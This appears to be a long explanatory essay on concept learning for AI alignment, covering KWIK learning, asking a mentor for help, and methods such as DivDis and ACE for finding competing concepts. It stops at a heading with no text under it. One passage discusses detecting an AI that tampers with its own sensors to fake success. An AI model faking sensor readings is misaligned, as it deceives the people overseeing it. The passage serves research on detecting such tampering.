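In active learning, the learner chooses its own questions. It should ask about a case that about half the candidate concepts include, so that either answer rules out about half of them. Narrowing 1,024 candidates to one then takes 10 questions, and narrowing a million takes 20.

*Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning*, a post on alignment and learning theory, explains the appeal of active learning. A learner trained on a fixed sample has a guarantee only for new cases from the same source. A learner that corrects itself as cases arrive can keep its total errors low even if an adversary picks the cases. But it can't control when the errors happen, and one may fall on the decision that matters most. Active learning could in principle find the right concept without making mistakes along the way.

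However, a case that splits the candidates evenly may not exist. Suppose a shop has 1,023 sealed burritos, of which at most one has spoiled. There are 1,024 candidates, one for each burrito that might be bad and one for "none of them". Opening a good burrito rules out only one candidate, so the learner may have to open all 1,023. The post describes the general pattern, in which a base rule has many variants that each differ from it at one point.

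A learner could rule out candidates faster if it could ask for more than the label of one item. For example, asking "Is any of the first 512 spoiled?" would halve the candidates. Taylor and colleagues mention a 2016 method by Beygelzimer and others in which the learner proposes a rule and requests a counterexample, which can speed up learning exponentially. In the shop, one request would be enough, because the teacher would either produce the spoiled burrito or confirm that there isn't one. But the teacher would have to understand the proposed rule and search for a counterexample.

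### Answering only when every candidate agrees

Often the learner can't choose which cases it sees. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a kind of learning for this situation, usually called KWIK. An adversary may choose both the correct rule and every case. The learner either answers or abstains by saying "I don't know", and it sees the correct label only when it abstains. It must never answer wrongly, apart from a small permitted chance that the whole run fails, and there must be a fixed limit on how often it abstains.

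With a finite list of candidates and reliable labels, the simplest KWIK algorithm answers when all the survivors agree and abstains otherwise. On the fruit example it might run like this:

| Case | Candidates that accept it | What the learner does | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red plum | all three | answers "yes" | all three |
| Fire engine | "red object" | asks, and hears "no" | "red fruit", "fruit" |
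| Banana | "fruit" | asks, and hears "no" | "red fruit" |
| Red bus | none | answers "no" | "red fruit" |

Each abstention removes at least one candidate, so a learner that starts with |H| candidates abstains at most |H| − 1 times, which is two times in this example.

This can take far less work than checking every case. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where a fight breaks out whenever one regular, the instigator, is present without another, the peacemaker. With ten regulars there are 1,024 possible groups, but only 90 ways to pick the instigator and the peacemaker, so the learner abstains at most 89 times.

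KWIK's guarantee does not assume that new data will resemble the old, so it also holds when the learner's own behaviour affects what it sees next. Taylor and colleagues point out that an enemy might start disguising its tanks after learning that a detector was in use, which would void any guarantee that relies on that assumption.

When labels are unreliable and people sometimes disagree about the same burrito, the learner has to ask about it repeatedly to estimate how often they would accept it. By Li and colleagues' formula, estimating this to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 185 questions for each kind of burrito.

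### The region of agreement

An AI that makes things can use the version space without asking any questions. Taylor and colleagues suggest defining the conservative concept as the set of unambiguously positive cases, which here means those that fit every candidate concept. In the fruit example, these are the red fruits. The learner doesn't need "red fruit" as a candidate to be this conservative, because only red fruits fit both "fruit" and "red object."

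The rule "a filling wrapped in a flour tortilla" fits the five good burritos, and so does the same rule with "no ricin", "no botulinum toxin" or "no glass" added. A learner that accepts a burrito only if it satisfies every rule that fits the examples will reject one containing poison or glass, even though nobody showed it a poisoned burrito.

The rule "made on a Tuesday" also fits if the cook made all five burritos on a Tuesday. Adding a candidate rule can shrink the set of things that every candidate accepts, but never enlarge it. If one candidate accepts only the examples themselves, as in Arbital's number game, the set contains nothing else. Requiring unanimity therefore gives a useful concept only if something keeps the list of candidates reasonable. The learner can then widen the set safely by asking the user questions. If the user approves a burrito made on a Wednesday, the learner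 drops the Tuesday rule but keeps the rule about ricin.

### What happens with a rich set of rules?

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, show that requiring unanimity can make a learner abstain many times. Suppose the concept contains exactly one string of n binary digits. A learner that may make one mistake can answer "no" until it is wrong, and then it knows the concept. A KWIK learner has to abstain on every new string until the right one turns up, which can mean up to 2ⁿ − 1 abstentions, or over a million for strings of 20 digits. Rules that join several conditions with "and" have a similar problem.

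Even a simple boundary can take many questions to learn when someone else chooses the cases. Suppose a burrito is safe up to some unknown age, with 1,024 possible cut-offs. A learner that picks its own test burritos can halve the remaining cut-offs with each question and find the right one in 10 questions. An adversary can instead always present the oldest burrito still in doubt, so each answer rules out only one cut-off and the learner abstains 1,023 times.

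Allowing a few mistakes reduces the abstentions dramatically. For 1,024 candidates, Sayedi and colleagues' method gives these limits:

| Mistakes allowed | Most abstentions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 10 | 0 |

With one mistake allowed, the learner follows the majority whenever fewer than 32 candidates dissent, and abstains otherwise. Each abstention removes at least 32 candidates, so the learner abstains at most 32 times before the mistake. The mistake leaves fewer than 32 candidates, which ordinary KWIK learning can handle. A refinement lowers the total number of abstentions from 64 to about 45. In the shop with the sealed burritos, though, the one permitted mistake is serving the spoiled burrito, so allowing it is reasonable if the worst result is a stomach ache, but not if the result could be botulism.

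A learner that considers all computer programs is in the same position as the shop. For any program that fits the data and any case the learner hasn't seen, another program gives the same answers everywhere except on that case. The programs that fit the data therefore never all agree on a new case, so the learner asks about every one.

The obvious remedy is to give longer programs less weight, so that the learner can ignore an exception that takes, say, 30 extra bits to state. *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* mentions this remedy but leaves open whether it works. If the learner describes burritos by their ingredients, "except when it contains ricin" may also take 30 bits, so a cut-off that discards the silly exceptions can discard the deadly ones as well. A commenter suspected that the result depended mostly on the choice of candidates, and the reply largely agreed,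 adding that a set tends to be either hard to split or not very general.

### When none of the candidates is right

KWIK learning also relies on realisability. Suppose the teacher meant "anything but carrots", which isn't one of the three candidates. The learner asks about the fire engine, hears "yes", and is left with "red object". It then wrongly answers "no" for the banana without asking, and never finds out, because it sees labels only when it abstains. If the banana comes first, the learner ends up with "fruit" and is wrong about the fire engine instead.

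Szita and Szepesvári (2011) extended KWIK to some cases where no candidate is exactly right. Taylor and colleagues say this "agnostic" version is severely limited, because the number of labels can grow exponentially with the number of features, even for linear rules.

Montasser (2026), in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, gets better results by requiring less. Some cases come from one fixed source, an adversary inserts others, and the labels can be arbitrary. The algorithm uses brackets, which are pairs of nested rules with candidate rules between them. A bracket answers where its two rules agree and abstains where they differ. The inner rule is in effect a conservative concept, since the candidates in between accept everything it accepts. The algorithm keeps many brackets and shifts weight away from those that answer wrongly.

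In one setting, the learner's errors beyond those of the best candidate and its abstentions on ordinary cases each grow roughly as T^(2/3) over T cases. In a million cases, that means around 10,000 of each, ignoring factors that depend on the class of rules. Abstaining on an inserted case is not penalized, which suits an AI that should hesitate over strange designs. However, the learner may still be wrong about a third of the cases if the best candidate is.

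Earlier in the year, *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) had left open whether guarantees of this kind hold for every class of finite VC dimension when the adversary can react to the learner. The adversary must be restricted in some way because, as Montasser notes, learning with abstention is impossible even for intervals on a line if every case is adversarial.

Two older methods can represent doubt without requiring unanimity. A Bayesian classifier gives each candidate concept a probability. In the tank story, suppose it starts out favouring brightness over tanks by 9 to 1. Photographs of sunny tanks fit both concepts, so the odds never change, and a tank on a cloudy day gets a 10% chance of counting, which is enough doubt to justify a question. But if the prior halves with each extra bit of description, and "tank" takes 20 more bits to state than "bright",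 the chance falls to about one in a million. Taylor and colleagues say the trick is having the right variables, and a classifier with no variable for tanks can't give the tank concept any probability at all.

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels for each case and guarantees that the set contains the correct one, say, 95% of the time, which still allows 50 misses in 1,000 burritos. If the learner often can't tell which label is right, it has to include both. The guarantee assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The photographs from the two original days meet this condition, and brightness sorts them perfectly, so a conformal predictor built on brightness could give a single label for each one and always be right. Photographs from a new day break the condition, so the guarantee no longer applies when the ambiguity starts to matter.

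*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) drops the exchangeability assumption for language models. An adversary chooses the questions and the correct answers, and the system learns when to say "I don't know" from feedback on its own replies. Because the system learns partly from its wrong answers, it suits tasks where a wrong answer is acceptable.

### A sharper boundary or a different idea?

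Yudkowsky doubted that any of this was quite the right problem. In his tank example, the learner first settles on brightness as the concept. Like a good active learner, it then asks the user about the cases it is unsure of, which are random fields of pixels at medium brightness. The user has no idea what is going on and labels them all "not tanks", so the learner concludes that only quite sunny pictures count as tanks. If it began with 1,024 possible brightness levels, it could find the exact cutoff in ten questions and still have the wrong concept.

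Yudkowsky wanted a learner that notices "more than one plausible idea" behind the examples. Counting candidates doesn't capture this. If "contains a tank" joins the 1,024 brightness rules as a candidate, a photograph of a tank on a dark day splits the candidates 1 to 1,024. By the halving criterion, that makes it one of the worst questions, although a person would ask it first. A grey field of medium brightness splits them about evenly, so the learner asks about grey fields instead. After ten of them, only one brightness rule and "contains a tank" remain, and the learner asks about the dark tank. This works only if "contains a tank" was among the candidates, and anyone who used the detector before then might still get a classification based on brightness.

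Grouping the candidate rules corrects the order of the questions. If the learner gives half its total weight to the brightness rules as a group and half to "contains a tank", asking about the dark tank becomes as useful as asking about any grey field. But a person or a method has to supply the grouping, which treats the 1,024 brightness thresholds as one idea and "contains a tank" as another.

Yudkowsky listed some ways to look for the missing idea. The learner could check whether the positive examples share something that its rule leaves out. It could also generate random instances of its own concept and test whether they look different from the real examples. In the tank story, these instances might be bright fields of noise, which plainly differ from photographs of tanks. Or it could block the concept it has learned and try to learn another, which is close to what some neural methods now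 do. The next concept might be the angle of the shadows, so the learner may have to repeat this several times.

Letting a learner abstain can reduce the effort it spends on a concept's exact boundary. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) shows that a neural network allowed to abstain can learn with a number of labels that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the accuracy required. This leaves more questions for checking whether a different concept also fits the examples, but the learner must come up with that concept before it can ask about it.

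### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

Newer theoretical work aims to limit the damage from wrong answers instead of forbidding them all. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent that can act or ask a mentor at each step. Each action has some probability of avoiding an irreparable disaster, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's overall chance of avoiding one. Plaut and colleagues want this chance to approach the mentor's as the number of steps T grows, while the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls to zero.

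They assume the following:

- The mentor has a fixed policy and shows its action when asked. It doesn't have to be perfect, but the agent only learns to be about as safe as the mentor.
- What the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The difference in risk is at most L times the distance between the two situations, a condition they call local generalisation.
- The agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and standard measures of that class's flexibility are finite. For one of these measures, the inputs must also be partly random.

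Without the last condition, any agent that asks at a falling rate is almost certain to cause a disaster in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible inputs into many short sections, each with its own safe action. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L = 1, and the agent takes a million steps but asks far fewer than 10,000 questions. It has to guess in most sections and is wrong about half the time. Local generalisation keeps the average risk of disaster from a wrong guess to 0.0025%, but after half a million wrong guesses, the agent's chance of having avoided disaster is only about 4 in a million.

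When the condition holds, the following algorithm works. The agent gives more weight to policies that match the mentor's past answers, and uses them to propose an action. It then finds the earlier situation most similar to the current one in which the mentor took that action, and asks for help if the two are too different.

If n numbers describe each situation, the questions grow roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, lowered this to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Leaving out constants and logarithms, these are the shares of a million steps on which the agent would ask:

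| Numbers describing a situation | 2024 bound | 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

A burrito takes far more than ten numbers to describe, so the agent would ask about nearly everything for a very long time. The 2025 paper acknowledges this and suggests that an initial set of examples could help a lot.

Its main advance is to cover actions that permanently change the agent's later options. The agent must now earn high rewards as well as avoid disaster, and its score suffers if an early action leads it somewhere worse than the mentor would have gone. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent can still approach the mentor's performance while asking for help less and less often. They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is.

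Local generalisation also brings back the problem of similarity. If a milligram of toxin turns a good burrito into a deadly one, and distance is the difference in ingredients, then L is at least 1 per milligram. Keeping the risk of a copied decision below 1% would require an earlier burrito whose ingredients differ by less than a hundredth of a milligram. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a spot on an X-ray becomes much more dangerous above 3 mm. They answer that a better encoding would treat 3 mm and 3.1 mm as dissimilar. That is true, but such an encoding must already reflect which differences are dangerous.

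A mentor may not be available. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) let the agent either follow an existing policy or do nothing, which always scores zero. The policy works in familiar conditions but could do unlimited harm elsewhere. An agent that starts by trying things regardless of how unfamiliar they are can have an infinite expected loss. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no agent can guarantee good results, because the only safe choice is to do nothing forever, which may give up everything the policy could have scored. Between these extremes, their algorithm follows the policy only inside a trusted region around familiar situations, and its average loss per step falls to zero.

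Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, make an agent cautious without measuring distance. Their idealised agent considers all computable environments and believes that rewards could be as low as some large negative number, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose it reliably earns 0.9 and believes the worst possible reward is −100. A new scheme that would otherwise earn 1 is worth trying only if the chance of the worst outcome is below about one in a thousand. Since the agent can't rule out disaster in an unfamiliar situation, it prefers what it knows. Mentors take over when even its best plan looks bad, and also at random times that become rarer.

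The agent's performance approaches that of its best mentor, and the exponent in the bound doesn't grow with the number of features. But nobody can compute the agent exactly, and the result again assumes realisability, meaning that the true environment is among those the agent considers. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that if a short program can recognise some kind of event, the agent's own planning won't cause the first such event before a mentor does. So the agent wouldn't be the first to put peanuts in a burrito. Once a mentor has done so for someone who can eat them, the result protects a customer with an allergy only if "peanuts for someone allergic" is simple enough to count as a new kind of event.

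## Can neural networks be trained to find the competing concepts?

Yudkowsky suggested blocking a concept to see what else the learner can find. This is easy when the learner has a list of rules, because a programmer can delete one. A neural network spreads its rule over all its weights, so there is no single item to remove. Training a second network from a new random start doesn't help much either, because it usually finds the same concept again.

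### Why ordinary training finds one rule

The problem appears when training data is underspecified, meaning that two or more features predict the label equally well. Suppose every photograph of a smiling face has the word HAPPY printed across it, and every photograph of an unsmiling face has the word SAD. The network starts out giving each label about a 50% chance, and training adjusts its weights in proportion to the remaining error. Once the network can give the correct label a 99.9% chance by reading the words, each photograph changes the weights 500 times less than it did at the start, so further training teaches it almost nothing about mouths.

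When several features fit the training examples, networks tend to learn the simplest one, which is called simplicity bias. Harshay Shah and colleagues gave the standard demonstration in 2020. Each of their images joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, and a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that every network they trained relied entirely on the digit, so swapping the photograph for another didn't change the answers. Larger networks, adversarial training and ensembles made no difference. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes other findings that networks tend to rely on easy features even when harder ones predict the label better, and that even networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions.

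Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict which feature a network will choose by measuring the length of a message, much as the size principle does. The learner pays for stating the rule, and then for correcting its predictions of the N labels:

total cost = bits to state the rule + N × average bits per label

Suppose "bright" takes 200 bits to state, "contains a tank" takes 5,000, and brightness gives the wrong answer for 10% of the photographs. Encoding the labels takes another 0.47 bits per photograph with the brightness rule and none with the tank rule, so the tank rule gives the shorter total description after about 10,200 photographs. But if brightness predicts every label, as in the fable, it needs no extra bits either, and the learner never switches to the tank rule, however many photographs it sees.

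To test this, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell low handwritten digits from high ones. The digits' colour was a simple but unreliable clue, and small watermarks were a complicated one. The formula predicted the dataset sizes at which the networks would switch from one feature to another. These predictions had a correlation of 0.976 with the actual sizes, although the networks switched gradually. More data wasn't always better, because with enough of it the networks switched from the digit's shape to the watermarks, which predicted the training labels better but could fail in new conditions.

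"Simple" here means quick for a particular network to learn, which may differ from what a person finds simple. The bias affects Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, as well as image networks. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work from the same year in which the simplicity bias of Transformers was so extreme that researchers could construct noisy datasets the Transformers failed to learn.

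### Two heads that have to differ

The faces example comes from HappyFaces, a benchmark that the company Aligned AI released in 2022. In its labelled photographs, the word always matches the face. A second, unlabelled set also includes smiling faces marked SAD and unsmiling faces marked HAPPY, and the share of these conflicting photographs is called the mix rate. The learner must produce one classifier for faces and one for words, and its score is their average accuracy. Two copies of a word classifier would score 75% on a balanced test, by getting all the words and half the faces right, so only a higher score shows that the learner has found something about both.

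Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe a method called DivDis that can do this. It works as follows:

1. One network processes the image and passes the result to two or more "heads", which are small final layers that each give an answer.
2. Training pushes every head to give the correct answer on the labelled photographs.
3. Training also pushes the heads' answers on the unlabelled photographs towards statistical independence, so that knowing one head's answer doesn't help to guess the other's.
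4. A person labels a few of the photographs on which the heads differ most, and the system keeps the head that gets the most right.

The third step minimises the mutual information between the heads:

I = sum over all pairs of answers (a, b) of p(a, b) × log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

If both heads classify by the word, and half the photographs show the word HAPPY, each pair of matching answers has probability 1/2 instead of the 1/4 it would have if the heads were independent, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If one head classifies by the word and the other by the mouth, and all four combinations are equally common, the mutual information is zero. Lee and colleagues used mutual information instead of simply rewarding disagreement, because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another still relies on the same feature, and that pair also has 1 bit of mutual information. An optional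 extra term stops a head from giving every unlabelled photograph the same answer, which would also make the mutual information zero.

The last step needs few labels because when two heads disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. For the digits joined to photographs, one label was enough.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on datasets from which they had removed every training example that broke the misleading pattern. In Waterbirds, for instance, the remaining training images showed water birds only on water and land birds only on land. The table gives accuracy on whichever combination each method handled worst:

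| Intended feature | Misleading feature | Ordinary training | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of bird | Background | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| Heavy make-up | Big lips | 23.0% | 73.5% |
| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 67.1% |
| One sentence contradicts another | Words such as "never" | 22.8% | 71.5% |

An ordinary ensemble of two networks reached 34.8% on the birds. Using extra labels to pick the better network raised that to only 36.0%, because neither network had learned much about birds. Wavy hair was the only case where DivDis did worse than ordinary training.

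The gain was also small on a real medical problem. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a chest drain, which doctors insert as a treatment, and a classifier can learn to detect the drain. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the chance that the classifier ranked a sick patient above a healthy one from 71.7% to 73.7%.

EffiSciences' *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (2023), a contest on a website of the École normale supérieure in Paris, used images of faces with words printed on them. DivDis reached 97% accuracy on the practice set, where the intended feature was hair colour. On the main set, where the intended feature was age, it reached 64% after training on part of the data. A classifier that used only the printed words "old" and "young" would have scored 50%. EffiSciences says hair colour is much simpler to classify than age, so DivDis's second head seems to have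 its own simplicity bias.

### Disagreeing on only some cases

DivDis works best when the two concepts are independent in the unlabelled data. If words and faces conflict in only 10% of the photographs, a network that reads the words correctly and one that reads the faces correctly still agree on the other 90%, and DivDis penalises that agreement. D-BAT, a similar method that Matteo Pagliardini and colleagues published in 2022, is stricter because it trains a second network to disagree with the first on every unlabelled case.

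In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied the mix rate in the dataset of digits joined to photographs. Both methods lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy as the data moved away from their assumptions, and adding more heads or changing the strength of the penalty didn't make up for the loss.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) require less disagreement in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. In ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), the user sets a lower bound on the mix rate, and training encourages the heads to disagree on only that share of the unlabelled cases.

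Take 1,000 unlabelled photographs and a bound of 10%. Two heads can disagree in two ways, happy/sad or sad/happy, so ACE by default looks for 50 photographs of each kind. It finds them by multiplying the heads' probabilities. If the first head gives "happy" a 70% chance and the second gives it 40%, the score for happy/sad is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, and the score for sad/happy is 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%. ACE picks the 50 photographs with the highest score for each kind and trains the heads as though those answers were correct:

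loss on unlabelled data = average over the happy/sad picks of [−log p₁(happy) − log p₂(sad)] + average over the sad/happy picks of [−log p₁(sad) − log p₂(happy)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two heads' probabilities. The other 900 photographs add nothing to this loss, so the heads can agree on them. Both heads must still label the training photographs correctly. ACE repeats the selection throughout training, and slight initial differences between the heads grow into confident disagreements. In practice, it selects within small batches and gradually raises the bound from zero. When the two kinds of conflict aren't equally common, a variant picks the most likely disagreements regardless of kind.

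Daniels and colleagues prove when each method gives the correct pair of concepts the lowest possible loss. For HappyFaces, if both answers and both kinds of conflict are equally common, the correct pair fares like this:

| Mix rate | DivDis penalty | Cases that violate D-BAT's requirement | ACE penalty, 10% bound | ACE penalty, 50% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 90% | none | some |
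| 25% | 0.19 bits | 75% | none | some |
| 50% | none | 50% | none | none |
| 75% | 0.19 bits | 25% | none | none |
| 100% | 1 bit | none | none | none |

A bound above the true mix rate forces ACE to pick photographs where the correct concepts agree. A very low bound avoids this but gives the heads less guidance, because many wrong pairs also score zero. Daniels and colleagues point out that ordinary training passes the same test trivially.

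Their experiments on six image and text datasets mostly follow this pattern. With a 10% bound, ACE did better than the other methods at a mix rate of 10%, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose. With a 50% bound, it did best at mix rates of 50% and above, and poorly below that. Daniels and colleagues used the true test labels to match heads to concepts, so these results show whether ACE found the concepts, but not what it would take to choose between them.

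They also used the original Waterbirds images, in which a few training birds do appear on the wrong background. On the worst combination, ACE with a 50% bound classified 70.9% of the birds correctly, against 67.7% for DivDis and 51.1% for ordinary training. The lead over DivDis was smaller than the variation between runs. ACE had a clearer lead on the other concept, the background, which it identified correctly 90.7% of the time, against 72.9% for DivDis.

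Another test resembles the problem of an AI that fools its own camera. A model learns from cases where the sensors are accurate, then has to tell real successes from faked ones. On a task about a diamond in a vault, ACE came within one percentage point of the best existing method. On a task about generated stories, it did better than the simple baselines but worse than the best method. That method learns from failed tampering attempts, where the sensors disagree. ACE doesn't need such examples, so it might still work against an AI whose tampering never makes the sensors disagree.

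Daniels and colleagues say ACE is sensitive to the choice of bound. They suggest trying many bounds and keeping the highest one that doesn't sharply increase the loss on withheld data, but they used the correct answers to decide how much of an increase to allow. They also describe a more basic limitation, which is that the heads can satisfy the training objective by disagreeing about some unrelated feature, as long as both still fit the labels.

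### The tanks and the coin

Aligned AI had shown earlier versions of its approach on two well-known problems. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated the tank story by training an image model on tanks in bright light and empty forests in dim light, which the model learned to tell apart by brightness. Their algorithm then used unlabelled photographs to find a second classifier, and the two images on which the classifiers disagreed most were enough to show which one recognised tanks. A reader who asked how the algorithm worked was told that the details would come in a later paper.

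In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied ACE to a video game in which a character runs past monsters and lava to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere. The ACE agent explored 50 of these levels without receiving any reward and formed two hypotheses about what the reward was for. A person could then choose between the hypotheses by comparing an image from each.

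| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple rule that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE agent pursuing both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after one human choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent got the coin mostly by running into it, and sometimes kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. When the ACE agent was in that situation, it went back for the coin. This is good evidence that the second hypothesis was about the coin. The size of the improvement is harder to interpret, because the final ACE agent also had 100,000 steps of practice on the new kind of level and the standard agent had none. Even with that practice, the ACE agent missed the coin in 28% of levels.

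### Is this just clustering?

A reader of the HappyFaces announcement objected that the task looked more like sorting unlabelled data into groups than handling an unfamiliar situation. An ordinary clustering algorithm might divide the unlabelled photographs into four groups. The labelled data would identify two of them, smiling/HAPPY and unsmiling/SAD. The two ways of attaching the other groups to these would give the two classifiers the benchmark requires. The reader didn't expect this method to win, because the clustering step ignores useful information in the labels, but thought a specialised algorithm might do better.

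The objection is largely right about how these methods work. ACE's confident answers push the boundary between "happy" and "sad" into regions with few photographs. Like clustering, this assumes that each concept's cases form separate groups. But clustering alone could just as easily divide the faces by sex, hair colour or the angle of the head, so the labels are needed to show that words and smiles are the relevant features.

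In *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery*, Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman raise a similar problem with tests in which a model sorts images into known and new categories. Most of these tests count only one grouping as correct, so a good score doesn't show whether the model used the labels or would have found the same groups without them. To check this for HappyFaces, a tester could relabel the same photographs by, say, hair colour and see whether the learner finds different concepts.

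Aligned AI's eventual aim was to detect a conflict from a single photograph, or even an imagined one. Clustering would be much less useful for this, because one photograph doesn't form a group.

### When the unlabelled data contain no conflict

Benoit and colleagues found that the accuracy of DivDis and D-BAT falls to chance when the unlabelled data have the same misleading pattern as the labelled data. If every unlabelled smiling face also says HAPPY, a head that reads the word and a head that reads the face give identical answers. The penalty still pushes the heads to differ, so they have to differ over something else. ACE has the same problem with any bound above zero.

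This could easily happen to the burrito-maker, since unlabelled photographs from ordinary kitchens would show almost no poisoned burritos. The AI's own candidate designs might be more useful, because a search for cheap burritos would turn up strange ingredients on which the heads would disagree. The CoinRun agent did something similar when it explored new levels itself.

Collecting more data helps only if it comes from different conditions. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) considers learners that compare data from several environments to find features that predict the label in all of them. If a misleading feature's relationship to the label doesn't vary between environments, it can be impossible to identify the right features even with unlimited data. A few very different environments can help more than many similar ones.

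Some methods look for a second feature using only the labelled data. Damien Teney and colleagues train many networks and penalise any two whose answers respond to the same parts of the image. This is closer to Yudkowsky's idea of blocking a concept, but Lee and colleagues found the method fragile. On four-panel images, it found several features at low resolution, but when they doubled the images' width and height, their version with eight or sixteen networks found only the simplest one. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports success on Shah's images with another approach. It treats the top-ranked components of a network's weights as the network's most important features, and gets networks to attend to the cars and trucks.

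### When many features could matter

In the four-panel images, each panel predicted the label perfectly. DivDis with four heads reached 99% accuracy on handwritten digits, 75% on house numbers, 66% on clothes and 53% on colour photographs. A classifier could have reached about 69% on the photographs, and 53% is barely above chance. Real data may contain many more than four such features. *UNMASK* (2026) searches text datasets for attributes linked to the labels, then tests which ones a trained classifier relies on. This can expose a shortcut, but the classifier may ignore the concept the user meant.

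Adding heads doesn't guarantee that one of them will be right. Benoit and colleagues prove that with 1,000 unlabelled cases, 1,999 heads could all fit the training data and disagree with one another on at least half the cases, while none did better than chance. In practice, raising the number of heads from two to five didn't meaningfully improve results, and DivDis got worse with as many as 64. ACE also becomes unwieldy, because ten heads can disagree in 2¹⁰ − 2 = 1,022 ways, and a 10% bound divided evenly among them comes to about one case in 10,000 for each.

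The methods work this well because networks are already biased towards some features, and the second head tends to find another feature that the network learns easily. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on varied data makes complex features easier to learn, because the network already has part of their description. The choice of pretraining and network design matters a great deal. Benoit and colleagues found that using the second-best model instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and that the best model for the birds wasn't the best for a set of household objects. Accuracy on a standard image-recognition test didn't predict which model would work best either, since the model with the highest score did badly with both DivDis and D-BAT.

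## How narrowly do people and current language models generalise from examples?

When several concepts fit the examples, which one a learner adopts depends on its inductive biases. Psychologists have measured these biases in people by showing them a few positive examples of a concept and asking what else belongs to it. Their results matter for value learning because a user who shows an AI five burritos probably expects it to generalise roughly as another person would.

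### People narrow a concept when the examples agree

Tenenbaum tested the size principle, under which each example favours smaller concepts, on eight people. In each trial they saw one or four numbers that a hidden rule accepted, then rated how likely the rule was to accept each of 30 others. After seeing only the number 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, though they rated 8 higher than 9 and 17 higher than 87. After they saw 16, 8, 2 and 64, nearly all their ratings were close to 1 for powers of two and close to 0 for other numbers.

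Those four numbers are also all even, but the size principle favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by about 2,600 to 1. When the examples were 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple rule, ratings dropped below 50% for numbers more than two or three above the highest example or below the lowest. Tenenbaum's Bayesian model explained 91% of the variation in the average ratings. Without the size principle it explained 74%, and a version that always chose the smallest rule explained 47%.

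Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, found the same narrowing when people learn words. They told 22 students that a puppet called Mr Frog spoke another language and wanted help picking out objects. The students saw one Dalmatian that Mr Frog called a "fep", or three, and then looked for more feps among 24 pictures. These included two more Dalmatians, two other dogs and four other animals. Similar trials used peppers and trucks, and two further experiments used toys with children aged three and four. The table shows how often people extended the word to other members of the everyday category, such as other breeds of dog:

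| Group | After one Dalmatian | After three Dalmatians | After three different dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 76% | 16% | 91% |
| Children picking out toys themselves | 31% | 13% | 47% |
| Children answering yes or no about each toy | 40% | 6% | 75% |

The second and third Dalmatians rule nothing out, because every category that includes the first one includes them too. A learner that only eliminates candidate categories would therefore give the same answer after three Dalmatians as after one. Adults picked the remaining Dalmatians about 95% of the time in both cases, so they hadn't simply become more reluctant to choose anything. Hearing the word more often doesn't explain the difference either, because in the yes-or-no experiment, the children who saw one toy heard its name three times, as often as the children who saw three toys heard the word.

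The narrowing may come partly from looking at similar things side by side. In three experiments reported in 2011, Spencer, Perone and colleagues found that people interpreted a word more narrowly after several examples of one kind only when they saw the examples all at once. Six examples shown separately didn't have the effect. The size principle gives the same odds whether examples are shown together or separately, so Spencer and colleagues attributed the result to attention, memory and visual comparison.

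Fernbach's experiments showed that people also don't reliably consider how someone chose the examples. An AI that always treated its examples as a strong sample might therefore generalise more narrowly than its user, especially if the user had shown it one burrito a week.

### Language models have made both mistakes

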